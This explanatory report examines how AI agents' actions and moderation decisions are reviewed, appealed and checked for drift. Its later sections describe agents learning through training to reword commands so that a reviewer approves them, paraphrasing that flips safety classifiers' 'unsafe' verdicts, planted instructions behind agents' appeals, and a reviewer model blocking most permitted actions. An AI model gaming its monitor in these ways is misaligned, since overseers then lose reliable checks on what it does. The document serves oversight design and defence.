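A human reviewer can also take responsibility for a decision, explain it to whoever it harmed and lose a job over it. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that developers leave most of this oversight to users without giving them the means to do it. A user who clicks through 200 prompts a day has formally approved everything the agent did but controlled very little of it. Keeping the prompts mainly to have someone to blame would be a poor use of that person's time.

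### Fewer cases, better evidence

Anthropic's study tested an approver who sees every command. The 13.6% figure is weak evidence of how well a specialist would do at the very different job of reviewing a handful of cases a day, each with the relevant facts attached.

In OpenAI's illustrative count, the user receives 720 requests under manual approval, but only three of them with an action reviewer. Someone with half an hour to spend would have 2.5 seconds for each of the 720 requests, or ten minutes for each of the three.

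Filtering also makes harmful cases more common in the queue. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, one in 1,000 was harmful, compared with 83 of the 483 that the reviewer blocked, or about one in six. A specialist who checked only those blocks would be much less exposed to the low-prevalence effect. But the specialist would never see the 17 harmful actions that the reviewer allowed, so the developer would still need random samples, with planted cases among them.

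Reviewers need more than expertise. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. A fluent draft is easy to accept, even for someone who knows the subject. A specialist therefore needs evidence from outside the agent's own account, such as which files a command would change, who owns them and whether a backup exists.

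Some products already let reviewers do more than approve or reject an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who may change the details of an action or add information before it runs. The same document mentions reviewing plans in advance and flagging irreversible actions. Experienced developers have formed similar habits on their own. The 17 interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) set limits before a task and worked out plans with the agent, as well as watching it and checking the result.

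For contested cases, a second opinion may help more than a longer review. Koshy and colleagues trained a model to predict which posts moderators would disagree about and sent only those to a panel. On one dataset, this was nearly as consistent as sending every post to a panel, but only a third of the posts needed one. On another dataset, 60% did.

Developers should also be careful about whom they ask. Only the user can say whether they meant to delete the branches on the server; a security engineer can't. But if the question is whether a particular change will break a database, developers should ask whoever runs it, because a user who doesn't know the answer may approve the change anyway. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This makes sense if they set aside time for the review and understand the system, but much less if the review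 is one more prompt at the end of a long session.

Specialists' skills can also decline. Mitchell and colleagues review evidence that people who rely on automation get less practice and become worse at stepping in when it fails. They recommend rotating reviewers and preserving time for skilled work. A database administrator who only reviews an agent's changes may, after a couple of years, no longer be the best person to judge them.

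## Appeals

An appeal is a request by an affected party to re-examine a decision. A specialist who checks a sample of decisions sees only those the company selected, but an appeal can bring up cases the company would never have selected and facts the first reviewer didn't have.

In March 2025, a TikTok user in Romania disputed the suspension of their account for hate speech. The case went to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions. TikTok supplied the post in May, and the reviewers found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), TikTok followed the recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike against the account.

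Appeals can fail at several points. If the platform doesn't give a reason for its decision, the user can't tell what to dispute. If the user can't add context, such as a note that a clip is satire, the second reviewer has the same evidence as the first. That reviewer must also be free to reach a different answer. If the appeal succeeds, the platform has to reverse every consequence of the mistake, including any strike against the user. It also has to find and correct the cause, or the same mistake can recur. Meta once kept removing copies of an image because it was in a bank used for automatic matching, even though users kept winning their appeals.

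A slow remedy may also do little good. In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude that complied with Meta's rules. Meta restored it in March 2026, too late to reach most of the people who might have seen it.

### The rules in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers most of these parts. Article 17 requires a platform to give the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons by the day a restriction begins. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the rule it applied and the ways to challenge the decision. The requirement also applies to milder measures, such as demoting a post or stopping payments for it. Platforms don't have to give a statement to people who post deceptive commercial content in bulk.

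Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users have at least six months to complain to the platform about a moderation decision, free of charge. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2024), a site about constitutional law, this seems to let staff supervise the system as a whole without examining every complaint. On that reading, a model could rule on thousands of complaints while staff check a sample.

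People could read every appeal, but it would be expensive. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million internal appeals in two years, or about 226,000 a day across all platforms. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 2,400 eight-hour shifts a day, and TikTok alone has 3,738 moderators for the EU.

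Meta's appeals may not have met even the simpler requirement to let users explain themselves. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta was breaking the rules on challenging moderation decisions. Facebook and Instagram didn't appear to let users add explanations or supporting evidence to their appeals, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Meta has since offered changes to its reporting and complaint systems. The Commission made these commitments legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

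### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

In late 2025, LinkedIn reversed about 69% of the decisions that users appealed, TikTok 46%, Instagram 40% and Facebook 30%. Over the DSA's first two years, all platforms together reversed 30%. These rates may not hold for moderation decisions in general, because users appealed well under 1% of decisions and the people who appeal are not a random sample.

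Suppose a platform removes one million posts with a precision of 97.6%, the figure TikTok reported, so 24,000 of the removals are wrong. People whose posts broke no rule are more likely to appeal, so suppose 10% of them do, compared with 0.3% of the people whose posts broke a rule. Suppose also that the platform decides every appeal correctly.

| | Wrongly removed | Rightly removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
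| Removals | 24,000 | 976,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appeals | 2,400 | 2,928 | 5,328 |
| Posts restored | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |

About 45% of appeals succeeded, although only 2.4% of removals were wrong. Appeals corrected only a tenth of the wrongful removals, because the other 21,600 people whose posts broke no rule never appealed.

In general, let e be the share of removals that are wrong, a_w the share of wrongly removed posts whose owners appeal, and a_r the same share for rightly removed posts. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, then

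overturn rate = (e × a_w) / (e × a_w + (1 − e) × a_r).

The overturn rate equals the error rate only if both groups are equally likely to appeal. Otherwise, the overturn rate can change while moderation stays the same. If a one-click appeal button raised the share of rule-breakers who appeal from 0.3% to 1%, the overturn rate in the example would fall from 45% to about 20%.

The gap between LinkedIn's 69% overturn rate and Facebook's 30% could arise in the same way. If both platforms had a precision of 97.6% and users appealed 10% of wrongful removals, those overturn rates would mean that users appealed about 0.11% of rightful removals on LinkedIn and about 0.57% on Facebook. These appeal rates are hypothetical, and LinkedIn may really make more mistakes, but the overturn rates alone can't show whether it does.

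Overturn rates are also a poor measure of the quality of the appeals process. If the second reviewer in the example wrongly decided 10% of valid appeals and 10% of invalid ones, the platform would restore 2,453 posts instead of 2,400. The overturn rate would rise only from 45% to 46%, even though the reviewer had rejected 240 valid appeals and restored 293 rule-breaking posts. A process that rejected every appeal would have an overturn rate of zero, which a reader might mistake for a sign of excellent moderation.

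Overturn rates are still useful as a warning. If one rises sharply while appeals grow in line with removals, as happened at YouTube in 2020, the platform should look for new mistakes. Reviewing appeals is also an efficient way to find mistakes. In the example, a reviewer who reads an appealed removal has a 45% chance of finding one, about 19 times the chance for a removal picked at random.

### Results from the out-of-court bodies

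Article 21 of the DSA allows a user who loses a platform appeal, or doesn't want to make one, to go to a certified independent body. The user pays little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. Its decisions aren't binding, but the platform must engage with the body in good faith.

Appeals Centre Europe has published the most detailed results. This table covers disputes from April 2025 to March 2026.

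| Subject of the dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed content | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended accounts | over 5,000 | under 150 | 35% |

People brought more than twice as many disputes about posts a platform had left up as about posts it had removed, and they won a larger share of the disputes about posts left up. Platforms evidently can't rely on the authors of removed posts to reveal all moderation mistakes.

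The results for suspended accounts are the least reliable because platforms seldom supplied the content that led to the suspension. When a platform doesn't supply the content, the centre can decide for the user by default, and it did so in 7,378 of about 10,300 decisions. Its overall overturn rate was 59% for the cases it reviewed, and would be 88% with the default decisions included.

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) reports an even higher figure for another body, User Rights in Berlin, which found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. That figure also includes many defaults, and the share was 72.1% in cases with a substantive legal review.

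Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives an overturn rate of 74% for October 2025 to September 2026 in cases where reviewers saw the content. Platforms' decisions may have got worse, but the mix of disputes also changed. Fraud and scams became the largest category from April 2026, and in the previous report the centre had overturned 80% of decisions to leave such content up, although that was only 45 cases. The centre also received 43,000 disputes, up from about 24,000 in the previous report's period, which overlaps with this one by six months.

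Winning an appeal often doesn't change what the platform does with the content. According to Eder and colleagues, platforms' final handling of the content matched User Rights' conclusions in close to 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta. Complainants got the result they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta. Two of the article's writers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in promoting the system, but the Meta figures don't make it look effective. *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study for the European Commission, also concluded that the system's effectiveness depends partly on platforms' cooperation.

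Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use these decisions to adjust their thresholds, clarify rules and retrain moderators. That would help far more people than the few who bring disputes. But a platform is unlikely to get much useful feedback on a post it won't supply. Google supplied two of the more than 850 pieces of content that Appeals Centre Europe requested in the year to September 2026.

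### The Oversight Board's decision on disabled accounts

Losing an account usually does more damage than losing a post, and it can cut the user off from the tools for appealing. In June 2026, the Oversight Board ruled for the first time on a permanently disabled account. The case concerned an Instagram user with over 70,000 followers who had posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face.

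In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board upheld the ban because the user's threats of serious violence were credible, but it criticized how Meta disables accounts in general. Meta's rules were spread over several pages, and some contradicted each other. According to one page, users could face a 30-day restriction after five strikes; according to another, after ten. Meta also had not published a framework for deciding when a single violation was bad enough for a permanent ban.

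The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case. Many came from people who didn't understand why they had lost their accounts, including some whom Meta had accused of posting child exploitation material. Others described appeals that Meta rejected within moments. The Board concluded that an appeal isn't effective if Meta runs "the same decision through the same automated process". It asked platforms to let users explain their case in writing, keep the reasons available after a ban, and prioritize human review in borderline cases.

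These comments don't show how often Meta disables accounts by mistake. The Board calls them anecdotal, and people with grievances were the most likely to write in. But even a low error rate would affect many people. McConnell, a Board member, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. An error rate of one in 1,000 would mean a million mistakes for every billion accounts disabled. McConnell also credits the company with launching an AI assistant that helps users see why Meta removed their content and how to appeal.

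The Oversight Board gave its advice on appeals as general principles rather than formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. The Board is now studying moderation by language models and, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), asks for evidence on how these systems should handle appeals, pass cases to people and be audited.

Meta had also missed the threats. The journalist found them and complained to people she knew at Meta, who got the account reviewed twice. In the first review, Meta removed a different post, which insulted her, and it identified the two threats only in the second. The Board objected that a target without such contacts would have had no recourse.

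### Who objects to an agent's action

With agents, misses like these are harder to correct than wrongful blocks.

| | On a platform | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful block | The uploader can appeal | The agent can try another way, or the user can override the block |
| Miss | People who see the post can report it, and complain if it stays up | The people affected may not notice, or may not know that an agent was responsible |

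A retry corrects most wrongful blocks with little effort, but it isn't an appeal. If the agent submits the same command again, the reviewer has the same evidence, the arrangement the Oversight Board criticized. The reviewer may also change its answer by chance, as Claude Code's reviewer did in Yang and colleagues' repeated runs. Letting an agent resubmit a blocked action unchanged would therefore make approval more likely the more times it tried.

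The user's override is closer to a real appeal because the user knows what they meant. Suppose the reviewer blocks the deletion of two branches from a shared server. If the user replies, "Yes, delete those two from the server," the reviewer has new evidence that settles whether the user wanted the deletion. A click on "Allow" would be much weaker evidence, since Claude Code users approve over 90% of ordinary permission prompts. Developers should ask the user to name the operation and its target, at least for actions that are hard to undo.

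If the target may belong to someone else, the system should also check who owns it or ask the owner.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI monitors how often users override Auto-review. That figure has the same weakness as an overturn rate, because users can override only the refusals they hear about. In the paper's illustrative count, the user would hear about only three of the seven refusals and none of the 713 approvals. Developers should also be careful about training a reviewer on overrides. Some overrides will correct real mistakes, but others will come from users who approve nearly everything, and the reviewer would learn to do the same.

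### Finding misses without complaints

#### Random audits

Checking a random sample of approved actions is the best way to estimate how many harmful ones get through, but a poor way to find particular ones in time to repair the damage.

In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, the reviewer allowed 17 harmful actions along with about 99,500 harmless ones. If people checked 1,000 approvals at random, they would have only about a 16% chance of finding any of the 17.

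A second automated reviewer could narrow the search by checking every approved action afterwards, when no agent is waiting. If it made errors at the same rates as the first reviewer, but independently of it, it would flag about 14 of the 17 harmful actions and roughly 400 harmless ones. People would then have about 410 cases to read, and about one in 29 would be harmful, compared with one in 5,900 among all approvals.

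The assumption that the two reviewers make mistakes independently is optimistic, because two reviewers that can't tell who owns a file will both miss the deletion of a colleague's file. People should still check some of the approvals that neither reviewer flagged, because those will include the mistakes both reviewers make.

#### Logged evidence

An auditor can judge an approval only if the developer has kept the evidence behind it. The record should include the action, the user's messages up to that point, any other facts the reviewer had, the rule it applied, and the versions of the model and the rules.

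Recording the evidence matters more than recording the reviewer's explanation. A model can produce a plausible reason that didn't determine its decision, but an auditor with the evidence can judge the action for themselves.

The log can also contain more detail than the refusal the agent receives. A very specific refusal might help the agent get around the block, but a person investigating the decision needs the full record.

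#### Reports from other people

People can report an agent's mistake only if they know an agent was involved, so they need a notice as well as a place to complain. When an agent changes something that belongs to another person, the system could tell the owner what changed, on whose behalf, and how to object. An agent's emails could include similar information.

Anyone affected should be able to use this reporting route, even without an account with the developer. Otherwise, they will be in the position of the journalist, who got help only because she knew people at Meta. In most cases, the organization running the agent should handle the report first, because it has the logs and can often repair the damage. It should pass confirmed misses on to the developer, whose reviewer may be making the same mistake for other customers.

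Some reports will be wrong, because people may blame an agent for something a colleague did. The organization can check the log without showing the user's whole conversation to the person who complained. If it rejects the report, it should give a reason and offer a second review, much as the DSA requires platforms to do for people who report posts.

Even a good reporting process won't help people who never learn they were harmed, such as a customer whose details went to the wrong company. Audits have to cover such cases, and an organization that finds one should tell the person affected.

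#### Undo

Reversing a decision is useful only if someone can still repair the damage. Deleted work should therefore be kept for longer than people usually take to notice that it is missing. A backup that expires after a week won't help a colleague who looks for a deleted branch three weeks later. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain about a moderation decision.

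The repair has to cover everything the action changed. If an agent gave someone access to a database, withdrawing the access doesn't remove any copies that person made. Restoring an old backup may erase good work done since, so an undo needs its own review.

Some actions, such as sending an email or publishing a password, can't be undone. A short delay before sending would give the user a chance to cancel, and a published password can at least be replaced. Where neither option would help, a later appeal can't remedy much, so the first decision needs more care.

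### The second reviewer and the agent's argument

When someone contests a decision, the second reviewer should differ from the first in a way that could change the result. As with escalation tiers, the most useful difference is better information. A different model might avoid some of the first one's mistakes, but that won't help if both lack a relevant fact, such as whether a colleague objects.

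Anthropic withholds the agent's own arguments from its reviewer because they can be persuasive without being true. Such arguments are attractive as evidence because the agent knows the task and can explain itself instantly, but they would be no more reliable on appeal, when the agent already knows that its first attempt failed.

An agent's argument is good evidence that an action is acceptable only if the agent is much more likely to make it when the action is acceptable than when it isn't. Suppose the agent claims that the user had given permission after 95% of blocks on harmless actions and 90% of blocks on harmful ones. In the example of 100,000 actions, about 17% of blocked actions were harmful. After this claim, the second reviewer should lower that estimate only to about 16%. The rates are invented, but if an agent can defend almost any action, its arguments are weak evidence.

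People who appeal a platform's decision often know something the platform doesn't, such as what a joke referred to. Like agents, they can lie, but making false claims takes them time. An agent can produce arguments with almost no effort, and if it is following planted instructions, those arguments may be an attacker's. Trębacz and colleagues found in adversarial tests that Auto-review could be misled into approving some commands.

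The second reviewer should let the agent point to evidence, since most blocks in the example were mistakes and the agent may know where the proof is. The agent could cite the user's message that authorized the deletion, or the record that shows who owns a job. The reviewer should then read that message or record directly and disregard the agent's description of it. If the agent can't point to anything the reviewer can check, the block should stay in place until the user or the owner answers.

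## Drift in reviewers, rules and material

An appeal can correct a single decision, but the standard behind thousands of decisions can also change unnoticed. Drift is an unplanned change over time in how reviewers apply the same written rule, or in the material they apply it to. It can come from the people who label items, the material itself, old labels made under a rule that no longer applies, or a new version of a model.

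The cause of drift matters because a fix for one kind can make another worse. For example, retraining a classifier on recent decisions helps if slang has changed, but if the labellers' standards have slipped, the classifier learns to repeat their mistakes.

### People's standards

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 people a series of 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants. By the end, those participants were calling dots blue that they would have rejected at the start. The judgments of the others, who saw a steady mix, didn't change.

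In another experiment, which was closer to moderation, participants judged 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In the dot experiments, the effect persisted even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they paid people to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, people's idea of blue narrowed instead.

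Something similar could happen on a platform that gets better at removing blatant hate speech. Its labellers would see milder posts and might begin to count rude ones as hateful, so measured prevalence would fall less than actual prevalence. This is an inference from laboratory work, and moderators' detailed rules and worked examples may keep their standards steadier than a participant's idea of "blue".

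Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that counting more shades as "blue" when blue becomes rare is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. A developer therefore can't assume that its labellers will grow stricter, or more lenient, as harmful actions become rarer, and has to test them.

### New material

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, measured how quickly a classifier's performance declines. They used about 256,000 reader comments that moderators at a large German newspaper had accepted or rejected. They trained a classifier on the first year of comments and tested it on the next eight months. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.655 in November 2019 to 0.473 in June 2020.

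The score dropped sharply in March 2020, when readers began writing about the pandemic. "Corona" appeared about 3,000 times in the March and April comments, and a classifier that relies on familiar words gets little information from a new one.

But the age of the training data explains only part of the drop. A second classifier, whose training data included comments from the test months, also fell, from 0.693 to 0.572, so the later comments were probably harder to judge. The gap between the two classifiers is a better measure of the effect of the missing recent data, because both were tested on the same comments. It grew from about 0.04 to 0.10. This may underestimate the effect, since two-thirds of the second classifier's training data was old too.

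Large language models recognize far more words, but new language still affects their performance. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from different years. GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on 2017 posts to 0.60 on 2022 posts.

Most of that decline probably comes from a change in the mix of posts. F1 falls when hateful posts become rarer, even if a model's error rates stay the same. Judging by the scores of one small model that apparently labelled every post harmless, hateful posts made up about half of the 2017 sample but only 29% of the 2022 sample. The published scores imply that GPT-4o caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, and that it wrongly flagged about 31% of harmless posts in 2017 and 36% in 2022.

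A separate experiment gives cleaner evidence. The researchers replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word of the same meaning, and GPT-4o's verdict changed for 9.4% of the sentences.

Users also switch to misspellings and code words to get past filters. Neither study separates this deliberate evasion from ordinary changes in language.

### Old labels under new rules

When a platform rewrites a rule, it may keep training its classifier on posts labelled under the old one. Suppose it allows a word it used to ban. Its training data contain 1,000 posts with that word labelled as violations, and moderators add 100 labelled as permitted. Ten of every 11 examples still follow the old rule, so the retrained classifier will probably keep removing posts that contain the word.

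This follows from how classifiers learn, but platforms don't appear to have published how many errors it causes. Its effects are also hard to tell apart from those of new material. In the newspaper study, the classifier was judged against the moderators' own decisions, so if the moderators became stricter during the pandemic, it would have seemed to get worse even on familiar language.

A language model can avoid the problem by reading the current policy in its prompt. *Case as Judge* (2026) explains that the platform can then change a rule without building a new training set. But small changes in the policy's wording or layout can alter decisions on the same posts.

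*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the level of detail in a policy affects models' verdicts. The models were given four versions of the policy of Bluesky, a social network, from a 242-word list of labels to about 3,000 words of principles and rules. One model gave the same verdict under all four versions for 95% of 1,000 random posts, and another did so for 96%.

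Only 2.7% of those posts broke the rules, so the verdict changed on more posts than a model should have flagged. Adding a few words to a policy would presumably change fewer verdicts than adding 2,700 words, but a platform can't know how many without testing.

### New versions of a model

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual posts. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same classifier for toxic language 40 times, changing only the random seed, a number that affects the model's starting point and the order of its training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about equally well. For 34% of the test texts, at least two of the 35 disagreed.

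The 34% figure would have been smaller if the researchers had compared fewer versions. For a platform replacing one version with another, the more relevant figure is the average disagreement between any two versions, which was 8.3%. About one decision in 12 would change, and the platform could miss this because overall accuracy would stay the same. The researchers deliberately used difficult texts, so ordinary posts would produce less disagreement. However, the versions also disagreed about some texts on which human labellers had been unanimous.

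Those were small models from before the switch to large language models, but updates to language models cause similar trouble. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and a new, generally better version gets wrong.

*aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a severe example in a model that grades chatbots for psychological safety. One round of training raised the share of failures it caught from 22% to 40%, but its kappa for flagging conversations that involved a crisis fell from 0.65 to 0.03. The model had begun to leave out the last field of its answer, which held the crisis flag. After the developers moved the field, kappa rose to 0.84.

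*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes a new version that scores everything higher or lower from one that ranks cases in a different order. An average score may not show which change has occurred. A platform can correct a uniform shift by moving its threshold, but no threshold will restore the old decisions if the order has changed.

Changing suppliers is even riskier. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven moderation systems on identical content and found systematic differences in their thresholds for classifying content about 125 groups of people as hate speech. When Meta told staff to switch from Gemini to Muse Spark, decisions about particular groups could have changed even if average precision didn't.

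A supplier may also change a model without announcing it. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked several chatbot models to repeat the same Wikipedia texts every two weeks. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. OpenAI had announced no change, and GPT-5's refusal rate didn't rise.

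The topic had only about ten pages, so the jump represents roughly four more refusals, some of which may have been due to chance. When the researchers repeated the request for the page on anti-abortion movements 100 times, GPT-4.1 refused 75 times, though it had not refused that page in the regular checks. A single run can therefore miss a change or show one that isn't there. A company that rents a model for moderation faces the same risk, although refusing to repeat a text isn't the same as moderating a post.

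### The feedback problem

A company can detect drift only if people keep labelling new items. YouTube wrote in 2020 that it needs human review both to train its systems and to check them. When software decides alone, most decisions produce no label. Some users appeal removals, but people may never review a post that the software allows.

Suppose a new insult spreads and the classifier scores posts containing it at 0.1. The platform leaves them up, nobody reports them, and they enter the next training set labeled as harmless. The retrained classifier then scores the insult at 0.05. The training data now mostly reflect the classifier's past choices, and each round of training makes the mistake harder to find.

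Majumdar and colleagues found that Bluesky's moderation system caught just 12% of the violations in a random sample of posts. When they checked 1,000 posts that the system had labelled, they agreed that about 84% broke the rules. A company that checked only labelled posts could therefore think its system worked fairly well while overlooking most violations.

The random sample contained only 27 violations, so the 12% figure is rough. The researchers also had to interpret Bluesky's rules without access to its moderators' instructions. But when they examined 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, they found that 35% broke the rules. The study shows that a company can't learn about these misses from its own enforcement records, though it doesn't show that a feedback loop caused them.

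Reviewing agent actions produces even less evidence. A blocked action never runs, so nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. An allowed action produces a label only if somebody notices the damage and traces it to the agent.

Trębacz and colleagues monitor Auto-review's approval rate, user overrides and frequently flagged commands, but the reviewer could get worse with little change in these figures. If one in 1,000 actions is harmful and the reviewer goes from approving 5% of harmful actions to approving 8%, the overall approval rate rises by only 0.003 percentage points.

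### How to check for drift

#### Build a reference set

A reference set is a collection of items with agreed correct answers. To build one, a developer should collect some items at random and others from known incidents and suspicious cases. Two people label each item without seeing each other's answer or the software's, and a third settles any disagreement. Majumdar and colleagues used two independent reviewers and a third for disputes to label their Bluesky posts, and the first two reached a kappa of 0.81.

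The developer should record which version of the rules each answer relies on. It should also withhold part of the test set from the staff who adjust the reviewer, so they can't tune the reviewer to it. It can then run the whole set on a schedule and before every update, repeating each run several times to separate real changes from chance.

A test set that never changes becomes less representative of current material. Di Bonaventura and colleagues found that models' rankings on four standard hate speech tests didn't predict their rankings on tests of changing language. The developer should therefore add recent items regularly but report results for old and new items separately. The Oversight Board also asks platforms to keep evaluating how their systems perform for the users most at risk, so the test set needs enough items about those users.

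#### Relabel old items blind

The developer can test the labellers by mixing old reference items, unmarked, into their normal queue. If the rule hasn't changed but the labellers now call an action harmful that they called harmless a year ago, their standard has moved. Reminding them to be consistent is no substitute for this test, because a reminder didn't work on Levari and colleagues' participants.

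Two people should also label some of the new items independently. If they start to disagree more often, the rule may no longer fit the material.

#### Sample what the reviewer allows

Random samples of allowed items break the feedback loop, because they produce labels that don't depend on the reviewer's suspicions. Together with the reference set and relabelled items, they also help identify the cause of a problem.

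| Observation | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The software's answers on old reference items change | A new model version, or an edit to its prompt |
| The software misses more in fresh samples, but its answers on old items stay the same | New material |
| People's answers on old items change | A shift in the labellers' standards |
| Mistakes cluster around a rule that changed recently | Old labels in the training data |

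#### Run old and new versions side by side

Before an update, the old version can keep making the decisions while the new one judges the same items without acting on them. To measure the difference in their number of mistakes, people then need to label only the items on which the versions disagree, because both make the same mistakes on the rest.

Suppose the versions disagree on 200 of 10,000 actions, and people side with the new version on 140 and the old one on 60. The new version makes 80 fewer mistakes, but the developer should still read the 60 negative flips. If ten of them are database deletions that the old version would have stopped, the new version may not be worth adopting despite its better average.

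Some disagreement will be due to chance. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) runs identical inputs repeatedly to measure how often the verdict changes, and counts only changes above that rate. It also records the model version and date of each test, because suppliers' updates can affect the results.

The method has two weaknesses for agents. It can't find mistakes that both versions make, and it works only up to the first disagreement in a session. If the new version would have blocked an action that the old one allowed, the agent would have done something else next, and nobody knows whether the new version would have allowed it.

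#### Refresh the labels

After changing a rule, a developer should search its training data for items that the change affects, and relabel or delete them. To keep up with new material, the developer can add recent items and gradually drop the oldest. Justen and colleagues note that nearly every method of adapting a classifier requires people to label some new data. Items that get uncertain scores from the classifier are especially useful for training, but the developer should add some random ones too.

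### How many items a check needs

Suppose a reviewer used to miss 5% of harmful items and now misses 8%. In a sample of 100 harmful items, that is only three more misses, which could easily be chance. To compare two periods reliably, the number of harmful items needed from each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The middle part of the formula measures how much the two samples vary by chance.

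All 1,055 items have to be harmful, because only harmful items can be missed. To find that many in each period, people would have to label about 39,000 posts if 2.7% break the rules, as in the random Bluesky sample, or about a million actions if one in 1,000 is harmful.

No developer will do that every month, so developers need a reference set with many known harmful actions. Running the old and new versions on the same actions also reduces the number required, because differences between two samples no longer affect the comparison. Suppose the new version misses four of every 100 harmful actions that the old version caught and catches one that the old version missed. About 430 harmful actions would then be enough to detect the rise in misses.

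The developer can use these actions to detect a change in the reviewer, but not a kind of harm that is missing from the set. To find new kinds of harm, the developer still needs fresh samples, weighted towards risky actions.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer that checks every month has about a 46% chance of at least one in a year. The developer should confirm any apparent rise with a second sample before changing the reviewer.

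### Drift in action review

Researchers have already measured some of these effects in action reviewers. They have recorded how decisions change when a developer updates the reviewer, and Anthropic has tracked the growth of users' exceptions. The effects of new tools, and of agents that adapt to their reviewer, are still mostly inferred.

#### Updates to the reviewer

In April 2026, Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI released a new version of the feature that summer. Even if the written policy had stayed the same, a different model could have applied it differently.

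In Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, the strengthened reviewer missed about 2% of the attacks that the earlier version had caught, a measured example of negative flips. Yang and colleagues found a more severe case in their tests, where a stronger model refused to give second-pass judgements and so blocked most permitted actions. Running the old and new reviewers side by side would have exposed both problems before release.

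#### New tools

New tools can cause the same problem for an action reviewer that new slang causes for a content classifier. A reviewer that has handled mostly files and code may have no rule about issuing refunds, and its reference set may contain no examples of them. If a company then connected its agent to the payment system, the measured miss rate would stay the same at first, even if the reviewer missed improper refunds.

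Before connecting a tool, the developer should write test cases for it, including some harmful ones. People could then check a large share of the tool's early actions, and a smaller share once the results are good.

#### Agents that learn which requests pass

Platform users learn from experience what a filter will block, and agents could learn this through training. If a developer trains an agent with the reviewer switched on and rewards it for finishing tasks, training will favour whatever the reviewer approves. The agent could learn to take safer actions, or to describe the same actions more reassuringly. Trębacz and colleagues watch for attempts to game Auto-review, but they haven't published how often these occur or whether they are increasing.

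Research on other safety models suggests that their verdicts can depend heavily on wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six models that screen text for harmful content. Paraphrasing reversed between 36% and 75% of the verdicts that a text was clearly unsafe, but fewer than 1% of the verdicts that a text was clearly safe. If action reviewers behave similarly, rewording would get harmful requests approved much more often than it would get harmless ones blocked.

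Anthropic's reviewer should be less exposed to this because it doesn't read the agent's messages, but an agent can also rewrite the command itself. Developers can reduce the risk by testing an agent with a second reviewer that wasn't used to train the agent. If the deployed reviewer's approvals rise while the second reviewer's don't, the agent may have learned to get the deployed reviewer's approval without becoming safer.

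#### Users' growing exceptions

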